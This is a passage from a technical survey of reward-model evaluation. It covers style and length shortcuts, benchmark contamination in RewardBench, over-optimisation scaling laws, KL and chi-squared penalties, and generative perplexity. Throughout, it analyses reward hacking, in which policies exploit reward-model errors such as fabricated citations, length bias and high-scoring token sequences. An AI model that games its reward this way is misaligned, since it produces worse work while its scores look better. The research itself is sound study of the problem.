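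A shortcut can go undetected in a held-out test. During training, a reward model can learn to score longer responses higher and memorise the pairs where the shorter response was preferred. Memorisation doesn't help on new pairs, so the model scores the longer response higher, and the test counts this as correct whenever the longer response was preferred.

#### Limits of the study

The estimates are noisy because each pair has only five held-out predictions. Training for three passes probably led to more memorisation than usual, since most developers would have stopped after the first, when held-out accuracy peaked. Using LoRA has the opposite effect, since earlier studies found that it leads to less memorisation than training all the parameters. The researchers got similar results in a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, but they don't extend their conclusions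 to models above 10 billion parameters.

The results are also associations. The analysis can link length to poor predictions, but proving that length caused them would require an experiment that changes only length. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest changing the models' internal representations. Several benchmarks use a simpler method, changing the responses or prompts.

### Style against substance

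A test can set a shortcut against the correct answer by making the worse response the more attractive one. *RM-Bench* (2024) does this with style. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the benchmark, each of its roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three correct and three incorrect responses. In each set, one response is concise, one is detailed plain text and one is detailed text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons:

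| Incorrect response → | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with formatting** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that didn't take style into account would do about equally well in all three groups. One that scored only style would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. Suppose a model instead gives a correct response 1 point more than an incorrect one, and adds 0.8 points for each step up in style. It gets all the easy and normal comparisons right. In the hard ones, the correct response leads by 0.2 when it is one step plainer, but trails by 0.6 when it is two steps plainer. The model's accuracy on hard comparisons is therefore 67%, but it would be 100% on a test where the better response is never the plainer one.

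*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. When style favoured the wrong response, even state-of-the-art models averaged 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Later models have done much better. THU-KEG's project page for *RM-Bench* reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge, scored 80.2% on these hard comparisons and 85.3% overall.

### Rewording that shouldn't matter

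*reWordBench* (2025) changes the wording or format of existing test pairs in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. If accuracy falls, the reward model must have been relying on something in the original wording or format. The edits include paraphrases and changes designed for particular subjects. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explains that the subject-specific edits apply to code, mathematics and safety prompts, where features of the subject may bias a reward model.

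All the leading reward models that the researchers tested were sensitive to such edits, and some edits pushed accuracy well below 50%. A model that could no longer tell the responses apart would score about 50%, so something in those edits must have made it favour the worse response. The paraphrasing results are less certain, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a few by hand. If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, a reward model may be right to change its score.

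A reward model can also pass a rewording test without telling good answers from bad ones, for example by giving every response the same score. *Reward Under Attack* found a milder version of this in process reward models, which score a mathematical solution step by step. Rewording a correct solution hardly changed its score, but the models often failed to detect reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. A useful test therefore needs some edits that should change the score and others that shouldn't.

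### When the right answer depends on the user

RM-Bench and reWordBench assume that one response is better for everyone. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the better response depends on what the user asks for. Zhou and Li took prompts from existing datasets and had language models write four responses to each, with different combinations of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each making a different response the best choice.

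One set of responses defines armed robbery. A very formal, terse definition matches a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one matches a request for an explanation to use in a community safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether a reward model ranks the responses the same way when the request is reworded. The full benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses and 13,164 prompts.

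Under this design, no fixed preference does better than chance, so a reward model has to take the prompt into account to score higher. A model that always favours the longest response will choose the same one for all four prompts and be right once. In pairwise comparisons it will be right exactly half the time, because ranking A above B is correct for the prompt that suits A and wrong for the prompt that suits B.

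Zhou and Li tested 24 models. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, and the highest success rate at picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. One language model that rated each response separately scored only 20.0%. Ties probably contributed, because judges often give several responses the same rating and the scoring counts a tie as a failure.

The type of test also affects which training method looks better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained policy's probabilities can serve as a reward. *RM-Bench* reports that DPO models outperformed conventional reward models. In *RMGAP*, a conventional reward model from the Tulu 3 8B family reached 62.7% pairwise accuracy, while the family's DPO model reached 55.4%.

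Language models wrote the prompts and responses in *RMGAP* and did most of the checking, so its correct answers depend heavily on them. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the data by hand. Because each prompt indicates the preferred style, the benchmark mainly measures whether a reward model detects such requests. Real users often don't say what they prefer, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still misjudge their preferences.

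### Contamination in RewardBench

Most developers compare reward models on public benchmarks, the most widely used of which is *RewardBench* (2024). Each of its prompts has one chosen and one rejected response, and the prompts cover chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. Its developers reused prompts from existing benchmarks and mostly picked the better response by semi-automatic methods, then checked the results manually. They acknowledged a risk of contamination, where test material also appears in a model's training data.

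Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained reward models on 80,000 carefully selected preference pairs, and one of the models reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then warned them that some of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. A script that searched for shared runs of at least seven words found 5,402 training prompts that matched 673 prompts in RewardBench.

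The Skywork researchers removed most of the overlap and trained the models again. If contamination had inflated the original results, the scores should have fallen, but they rose slightly:

| Reward model | Original data | After removing overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 94.3% |

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the overlap was between prompts, and a prompt alone doesn't indicate which of two responses is better. The training responses may have been quite different from those in the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. The gains are small and come from one comparison per model, so they don't prove that removing the overlap helped, but they are good evidence that the overlap hadn't inflated the scores by much.

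Public benchmarks can also become less reliable without any overlap with the training data. Developers who try many datasets and training methods and keep whichever scores best on RewardBench are fitting their choices to the test. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions this way. They raised the larger model's score to 96.8% by filtering the data further, but decided not to release that version yet because they couldn't tell whether the gain reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) criticises reward-model benchmarks more generally for relying on fixed sets of labelled pairs, when what matters is how a model handles new prompts and changing data.

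### How RewardBench 2 differs

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 largely from prompts that nobody had published. About 70% are questions that people had asked real chatbots and agreed to share. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
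|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Find the response without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Find the response that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Find the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Judge when a response should comply or refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Find the response that addresses the question |
| Ties | 102 | Rank all correct answers above all incorrect ones |

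Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model gets credit only if it gives the correct response the highest score, so guessing yields 25%.

Ties uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct colours score between 2.0 and 3.5, and the best incorrect answer scores 1.0, the order is right but the gap of 1.0 is smaller than the spread of 1.5. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from the lowest-scoring correct colour to the highest-scoring one than by replacing the best incorrect answer with the lowest-scoring correct colour. Pairwise accuracy can't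 detect this problem because it measures only the order of the scores.

The researchers also tried to remove shortcuts from the responses. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognising the best language model. For factuality, some incorrect responses contain ordinary mistakes, while others come from models that the researchers had told to make subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect, so a test made only of deliberate errors would have overestimated their accuracy.

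### Explaining the 20-point drop

Reward models score about 20 percentage points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Much of the drop could come from the switch from pairs to sets of four responses, rather than from models having memorised the old test. A model that ranks the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, ranks it above all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, so its score falls by 17 points with no change in its judgement.

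The three comparisons aren't independent, because the correct response has the same score in all of them. If that score is high, the response will probably beat every rival. If the comparisons were independent, a guesser would win all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³), but it picks the right response out of four 25% of the time. A model with 90% pairwise accuracy could score anywhere from 70% to 90% in the new format, depending on how much its errors overlap.

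A more realistic estimate assumes that the four scores are drawn independently from bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for the correct response. Under this assumption, a model with 90% pairwise accuracy picks the correct response out of four 78% of the time. *RMGAP* reports both measures for the same responses, so its results can be used to check the estimate. The model with the best pairwise accuracy, 70%, picked the correct response out of four 49% of the time. The bell-curve estimate for that model is 47%, while treating the three pairwise wins as independent gives 34%.

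Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8% on the first RewardBench. The bell-curve estimate for its score on RewardBench 2 is 86%, but it actually scored 75.8%. The change in format might therefore account for about 8 of the 18 points it lost. This calculation is rough because it treats all domains as equally difficult and ignores the special scoring of Ties.

The results by domain point to an explanation for much of the rest. Malik and colleagues based three domains of RewardBench 2 on parts of earlier benchmarks, so one can set them beside their closest equivalents:

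| First RewardBench | Score | RewardBench 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder chat questions | 91.4% | Focus | 93.2% |
| Safety | 92.0% | Safety | 94.2% |
| Reasoning | 96.1% | Mathematics | 70.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 95.8% | No equivalent | |
| No equivalent | | Factuality | 73.7% |
| No equivalent | | Precise instruction following | 40.3% |
| No equivalent | | Ties | 82.6% |

On Focus and Safety, the model did slightly better than before, even though it had to pick the correct response from four instead of two. The Focus prompts were new and came from real users, so new prompts alone don't seem to cause a large drop. But the incorrect responses in Focus may be easier to spot, because they answer a slightly different question. Most of the losses are in mathematics and in abilities that the first RewardBench didn't test separately. Precise instruction following alone lowers the model's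 average from 83% to 76%.

Verhoeven and colleagues cite the lower scores as evidence that reward models do worse when a test excludes prompts similar to their training data. But Malik and colleagues' overlap check compared the prompts with language model benchmarks, and they didn't measure how much unseen prompts affected the scores. The responses, domains and format changed along with the prompts.

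Malik and colleagues report one sign that some developers had tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench. Scores on that benchmark and the newer one agreed more closely for models the team had trained itself than for models from other developers. Tuning to the older benchmark could explain this difference, but the other developers' models also differed in many other ways.

Measuring the effect of unseen prompts would require old and new prompts of similar difficulty, with four responses to each from the same language models. If reward models did better on the old prompts, but lost that advantage when retrained without those prompts, memorisation would be the likely explanation.

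## How optimisation seeks out a reward model's errors

A reward model can pass a fair test on fresh pairs and still fail in use, because it is used on different responses. Test pairs are typical of what a policy produces, while best-of-N sampling and RLHF favour the responses with the highest scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimising harder for high scores can therefore produce more responses that the reward model overrates.

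### A rare error that usually wins

Suppose one in 1,000 responses a policy writes has a flaw that the reward model scores highly, such as a convincing reference to a study that doesn't exist. The reward model scores these responses above all others but correctly ranks every pair that doesn't contain one. A random pair contains a flawed response about 0.2% of the time, so the model's pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. In a test of 1,000 pairs, about two will contain a flawed response, and there is a 14% chance that none will.

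In best-of-N sampling, a flawed response wins whenever at least one appears among the N, which has probability 1 − 0.999^N. To see the effect on quality, suppose the quality of ordinary responses follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and flawed responses have a quality of −3:

| N | Chance that a flawed response wins | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
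| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

At N = 100, the benefit of choosing from more responses still outweighs the harm from the flaw. At N = 1,000, the chosen response is worse on average than one picked at random. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible responses. Two have a probability of 49% each, and the third has a probability of 2%. The third has the lowest true quality but the highest score. Because it is rare, scores and quality still correlate in ordinary samples, but best-of-100 sampling would choose the third response 87% of the time.

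### Ordinary noise among the top scores

Small, common errors also affect which response wins. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of only 1.25, while a perfect reward model would pick one with an average quality of 1.77. With 1,000 responses, the winner's average score is 4.6 and its average quality is 2.3, so half of the apparent gain is still noise.

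This kind of error makes the results disappointing but not harmful, because quality keeps rising with the score. Quality falls only if serious errors become more common as scores rise, as they do with the flawed responses.

Both cases are instances of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

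### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

Over-optimisation is expensive to measure with people, because each point on the curve requires many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10,000 of these pairs for testing and used up to 90,000 to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

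Next, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N sampling this is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, and the gold score starting from zero, these curves fitted the results:

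best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N it comes at *d* = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at N of about 1,400 and return to zero only at N of about 200 billion, because the divergence grows so slowly with N. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at *e* times that distance. (The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for the very beginning of training.)

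Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000. Its predictions held in a later experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for all sizes while β shrank smoothly, so larger proxies mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, though less smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

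A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was similar.

Gao and colleagues also expected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their results at N = 1,000 weakly supported this. This is encouraging for held-out tests, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The labels had no random errors, the training and test pairs came from the policy itself, and the gold reward and all the proxies were versions of GPT-3.

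The researchers think the decline comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher can lead the policy to write answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more doesn't improve them. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

The experiment can't detect errors in the gold reward itself, such as mistakes it learned from the people who labelled its training data.

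### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Later studies found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which need no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold reward. A quadratic in *d*, like the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

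*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the pattern when the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell while the score the policy was trained on kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A decline isn't inevitable, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which responses the reward model misjudges. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*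 (2026) argues that some errors help training.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If a developer has *M* comparisons and allows a KL divergence of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The logarithm arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2*M* random responses is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, and the data don't cover any others. This limit is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The theory also implies that the divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimising beyond that can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

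To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The trend remained when random noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers didn't train a policy, so these results cover only best-of-N sampling and a similar method that reweights sampled responses. They also used the gold reward to find the best N, which a developer can't do.

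Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model. If each round covers an equal part of the total distance *d*, and α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that *k* rounds add βd ln *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulations with a gold reward. Over-optimisation decreased with each round but didn't disappear, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

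### When a low average error limits the damage

A low average error on typical responses gives a guarantee if the optimisation is mild enough. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's error by ε, its root-mean-square error over responses from the original policy. Pairwise accuracy isn't enough to calculate ε.

Best-of-N sampling picks one of N responses drawn from the policy, so its probability of returning any given response is at most N times the policy's. If the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses is ε², its average squared error on the returned responses is at most Nε², and its average error is at most √N × ε. If true quality ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the limit on the average error is 0.4 at N = 16. At N = 100 the limit is 1, the entire range, so it guarantees nothing.

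Huang and colleagues' upper bound on regret adds a second term for the risk that none of the N responses is good. This term shrinks as N grows, but if N is too large, the reward model's errors may dominate.

They also prove that the √N growth does occur in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst cases, the errors occur on responses that are rare in ordinary samples but likely to appear when N is large, like the flawed responses in the earlier example. If the reward model overrates those responses by an amount *E*, ε is only about 0.03*E*, because they make up a thousandth of the sample. At N = 1,000, √N × ε equals *E*.

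No other way of choosing responses can avoid the problem completely. Its severity depends on coverage, which measures how often the original policy produces the responses that an ideal policy would give. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the original policy gives that answer once in 100 samples, the coverage coefficient *C* is 100. Huang and colleagues show that for any method there are cases where regret is at least ¼√C × ε. When *C* is 100 and ε is 0.1, this minimum is a quarter of the full range of quality. *C* has much the same role as the number *K* in Gleave and colleagues' result for EPIC. *K* also grows when a policy often produces responses that are rare in the test.

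*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar coverage argument to bound the regret of a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response. It first subtracts each prompt's average error, because that doesn't affect which response the policy picks.

### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best possible policy in RLHF gives each response a probability proportional to

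(probability under the reference model) × e^(score/τ).

Suppose flawed responses again make up one in 1,000 under the reference model and score 1, while all the others score 0. The penalty then has the following effect:

| Penalty strength τ | Share of flawed responses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A strong penalty keeps the flaw rare, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from correct scores. Held-out accuracy is the same for every value of τ, so it can't help a developer choose one.

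Huang and colleagues point out that this kind of policy can fail to reach the best possible guarantee whatever the value of τ. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of how much more often the policy produces a response. Raising the share of flawed responses from 0.1% to 50% produces a KL divergence of 2.8 nats, less than the 3.6 nats from best-of-100 sampling. Their chi-squared measure is 125 for the same change and 25 for best-of-100. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages a policy from concentrating on one rare response much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

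They turned this into a method for choosing among sampled responses. It weights each response by how far its score exceeds a threshold, then picks one at random in proportion to the weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, but it didn't fall with the new method.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the original policy gets a score above a million once in a trillion responses. A new policy that raises this to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average score, while its KL divergence from the original is less than 0.0002 nats. Its other responses can stay the same, so it gets a high reward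 with almost no penalty and no real improvement.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when quality has no upper limit, gradually weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, while its KL divergence from the original policy would exceed 13 nats. Complete failure is therefore unlikely for these models, but it is doubtful that their errors are independent of quality. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, which is related to quality.

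Gao and colleagues found that the penalty helped less in practice. At any given divergence from the original policy, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training sooner would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Reward models that differ only under PPO

A reward model that works well with one optimisation method can fail with another, because the methods use its scores differently. Fang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of reward model trained on MultiPref. Two were Bradley–Terry models, one trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response and the other only on the majority's choice. The third was a Gaussian model that predicted an average score and a spread. The researchers used each one to steer a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy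 and judged the results with UltraRM-13b as the gold reward.

Under best-of-N sampling, the three reward models did about equally well. Under PPO, gold scores soon fell for the majority-vote and Gaussian models, which the researchers attribute to the policy exploiting the reward model. Benchmark accuracy gave little indication of this drop. For the same training data and model size, the majority-vote model scored 75.9% on RewardBench, the Gaussian model 73.2% and the other Bradley–Terry model 71.7%. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, the order was reversed, with scores of 57.1%, 57.7% and 59.3% respectively.

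The scale of the scores may be part of the explanation, because it affects the KL penalty in PPO but not best-of-N sampling. Training on majority votes produced larger gaps between scores than training on vote shares, and the comparisons did not determine the Gaussian model's scale. Responses that the original policy hardly ever wrote can also become very common under PPO, so PPO can exploit errors that best-of-N sampling would rarely find.

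Fang and colleagues' own version of the Gaussian model, which they trained with two extra labels per response, stayed stable under PPO. Its best-of-N results also improved when they penalised responses with uncertain scores. The experiment used one small policy and one gold reward, so it shows that best-of-N results can miss a failure under PPO, but not how often this happens.

### When perplexity becomes the target

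Perplexity has the same weakness when researchers use it to judge generated text. They do this with diffusion language models, which start from random or masked text and refine many tokens at once. Calculating the exact probability that such a model gives to a held-out text is usually impractical, because the model could have reached the text in too many ways. Researchers instead measure generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the model's output under another language model, typically GPT-2 Large.

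Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain what goes wrong by comparing the two cross-entropies. Let *P* be the distribution of real text, *R* the language model that calculates the probabilities, and *G* the distribution of the generated text:

held-out: −Σ P(x) log R(x) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ R)

generative: −Σ G(x) log R(x) = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

*H* is entropy, which is higher for more varied text. In the held-out test, H(P) is fixed, so only a smaller divergence lowers the loss. Generative perplexity evaluates *G* instead, and making *G* less varied can lower the loss. The left side of the second line is an average of −log *R*(*x*), weighted by the probability of each text under *G*. This average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest value, so the generator with the lowest loss always produces the single text that is most probable under *R*.

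If *R* correctly gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "green" 0.3 in the sentence about Walden Pond, a generator that matches these probabilities has a generative perplexity of 1.84. One that always writes "blue" gets 1.43, which counts as better. In the held-out test, a model that was certain of "blue" would have an infinite loss the first time "green" appeared.

The average reward in RLHF has the same form, and the policy determines the weight on each score. Without a penalty, the best policy therefore gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Franca and Tong note that this holds for any method that scores one text at a time. The difference between perplexity and a reward model's accuracy thus comes partly from how people use the two models. A language model's probabilities are a good guide to text that people wrote independently of it, but a poor guide to text selected for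 its high probability.

The parallel isn't exact, because generative perplexity favours collapse even when *R* matches real text perfectly. The most probable text isn't necessarily the best, and one text can't represent all the others. If a reward model's scores were correct, however, always giving the highest-scoring answer would be fine for many questions.

To show that this matters in practice, Franca and Tong built generators that need no training. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, so its output is meaningless and always the same. They compared it with trained models and with real web text:

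| Source of text | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 |
| Conventional language model | 35.3 |

Periodic-400 also passed the usual check for repetition, which measures the variety of tokens within each text. It scored higher than real text because it uses 400 different tokens equally often. The check can't detect that all the texts are identical.

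Trained models can also score better on generative perplexity while their text becomes less like real text. As Franca and Tong gave CoBit-M more steps to refine its text, its generative perplexity fell below that of real text, but its samples became more alike and less similar to real text overall. With more steps, another diffusion model, ELF-B, repeated itself more within each text. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models on web text, but the worst average rank on six measures of similarity to real text.

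Subtracting the generator's entropy would remove the incentive to collapse, because only KL(*G* ‖ *R*) would remain, and that is lowest when *G* matches *R*. But nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of long texts from a practical number of samples. The KL penalty in RLHF includes an entropy term, which rewards variety and prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still favour a flaw, as the 96% in the earlier table shows.

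Franca and Tong also used four language models to compare pairs of texts. Three of them ranked all the untrained generators below every trained model, so they penalised meaningless text that generative perplexity had rewarded. But each comparison included only one text from each generator, so a generator that produced the same excellent essay every time would do well with all four.

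## Whether test scores predict the model trained with the reward

A reward model's test score is useful to a developer if higher-scoring reward models also produce better policies. To check this, researchers optimise copies of the same policy with different reward models and compare the policies' performance with the reward models' test scores. They have found correlations as high as 0.87, but among strong reward models the correlation can disappear or turn negative.

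### An early reversal

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came across an early warning sign. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model labels the preference pairs instead of people. For a task of summarising Reddit posts, they tried two ways of asking Google's PaLM 2 for labels. A short prompt just asked which summary was better. A detailed one explained what makes a good summary and told the model to reason before choosing. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, tested both on held-out human preferences, and used each to train a policy:

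| Labelling prompt | Labels that matched people's choices | Reward model's pairwise accuracy | How often people preferred its policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 77.9% | 41% |
| Detailed | 78.0% | 74.2% | 59% |

The less accurate reward model produced the better policy. Part of that policy's lead came from summary length, and correcting for this reduced the 59% to 55%.

This is weak evidence on its own, because two policies would come out in the wrong order half the time even if accuracy had nothing to do with the result. Lee and colleagues also picked each final policy from four saved versions, partly by reading a dozen examples, so luck may have affected the result.

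In their main experiment, though, the more accurate reward models again didn't produce better policies. They compared reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on PaLM 2's labels. The human-label models were more accurate on all three tasks, by 5.1 percentage points on summaries, 8.2 on helpful dialogue and 2.4 on harmless dialogue. But people liked the resulting policies about equally on the first two tasks, and on the third the human-label policy gave harmless answers 76% of the time, compared with 88% for the other. The accuracy test favoured the human-label models because its labels came from the same datasets as their training labels. Those models could gain accuracy by learning the annotators' habits, which wouldn't necessarily improve a policy.

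### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Measuring a correlation requires more reward models and a standard for judging the policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They optimised a policy against each reward model, once by best-of-N sampling with N = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. They also used reward models as the standard for judging the policies.

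Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. For each, the researchers measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold reward on pairs from RewardBench, and how much of the possible improvement the policy trained with the proxy achieved. If optimising the gold reward directly raises the gold score by 2 points, and optimising the proxy raises it by 1.5, the policy has achieved 75% of the possible improvement.

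| Agreement between accuracy and improvement | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation, which compares ranks | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Average of 1/rank for the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Kendall's tau is the easiest measure to translate into a decision. A tau of 0.66 means that accuracy and improvement put about 83% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.47 means about 73%. The value in the last row would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always produced the best of the nine policies, and about 0.31 if developers chose a proxy at random. Accuracy is a useful guide, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

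The 90 combinations amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests because they come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method. A proxy's agreement with the gold reward also stays the same when the two swap roles, so there are only 45 different accuracies. The PPO result also seems unstable. When Wen and colleagues tested the effect of a KL penalty on the same reward models, the Spearman correlation with no penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. It was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10, but differences of that size may be partly chance.

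The gold reward is also unusually similar to the proxies, because all ten models have the same starting point and the same training pairs. Human judgement differs from a reward model in more ways than flipped labels can reproduce. In a more realistic check, Wen and colleagues used public reward models for best-of-32 sampling and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Higher RewardBench accuracy again went with better answers, but models with similar accuracy still gave uneven results.

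### How much improvement accuracy should buy

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if a reward model's only fault were random noise. They assumed, as in the earlier example of ordinary noise, that quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves, so only part of any gain in score is a gain in quality.

They solved their equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality. The difference in score between two random responses has the same correlation ρ with their difference in quality, and for bell curves the two differences have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. That probability is the pairwise accuracy. The share of the gain in score that is real is ρ², which gives

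real share = sin²( π × (accuracy − ½) ).

Under best-of-N sampling, ρ itself is the improvement in quality as a fraction of what a perfect reward model would achieve:

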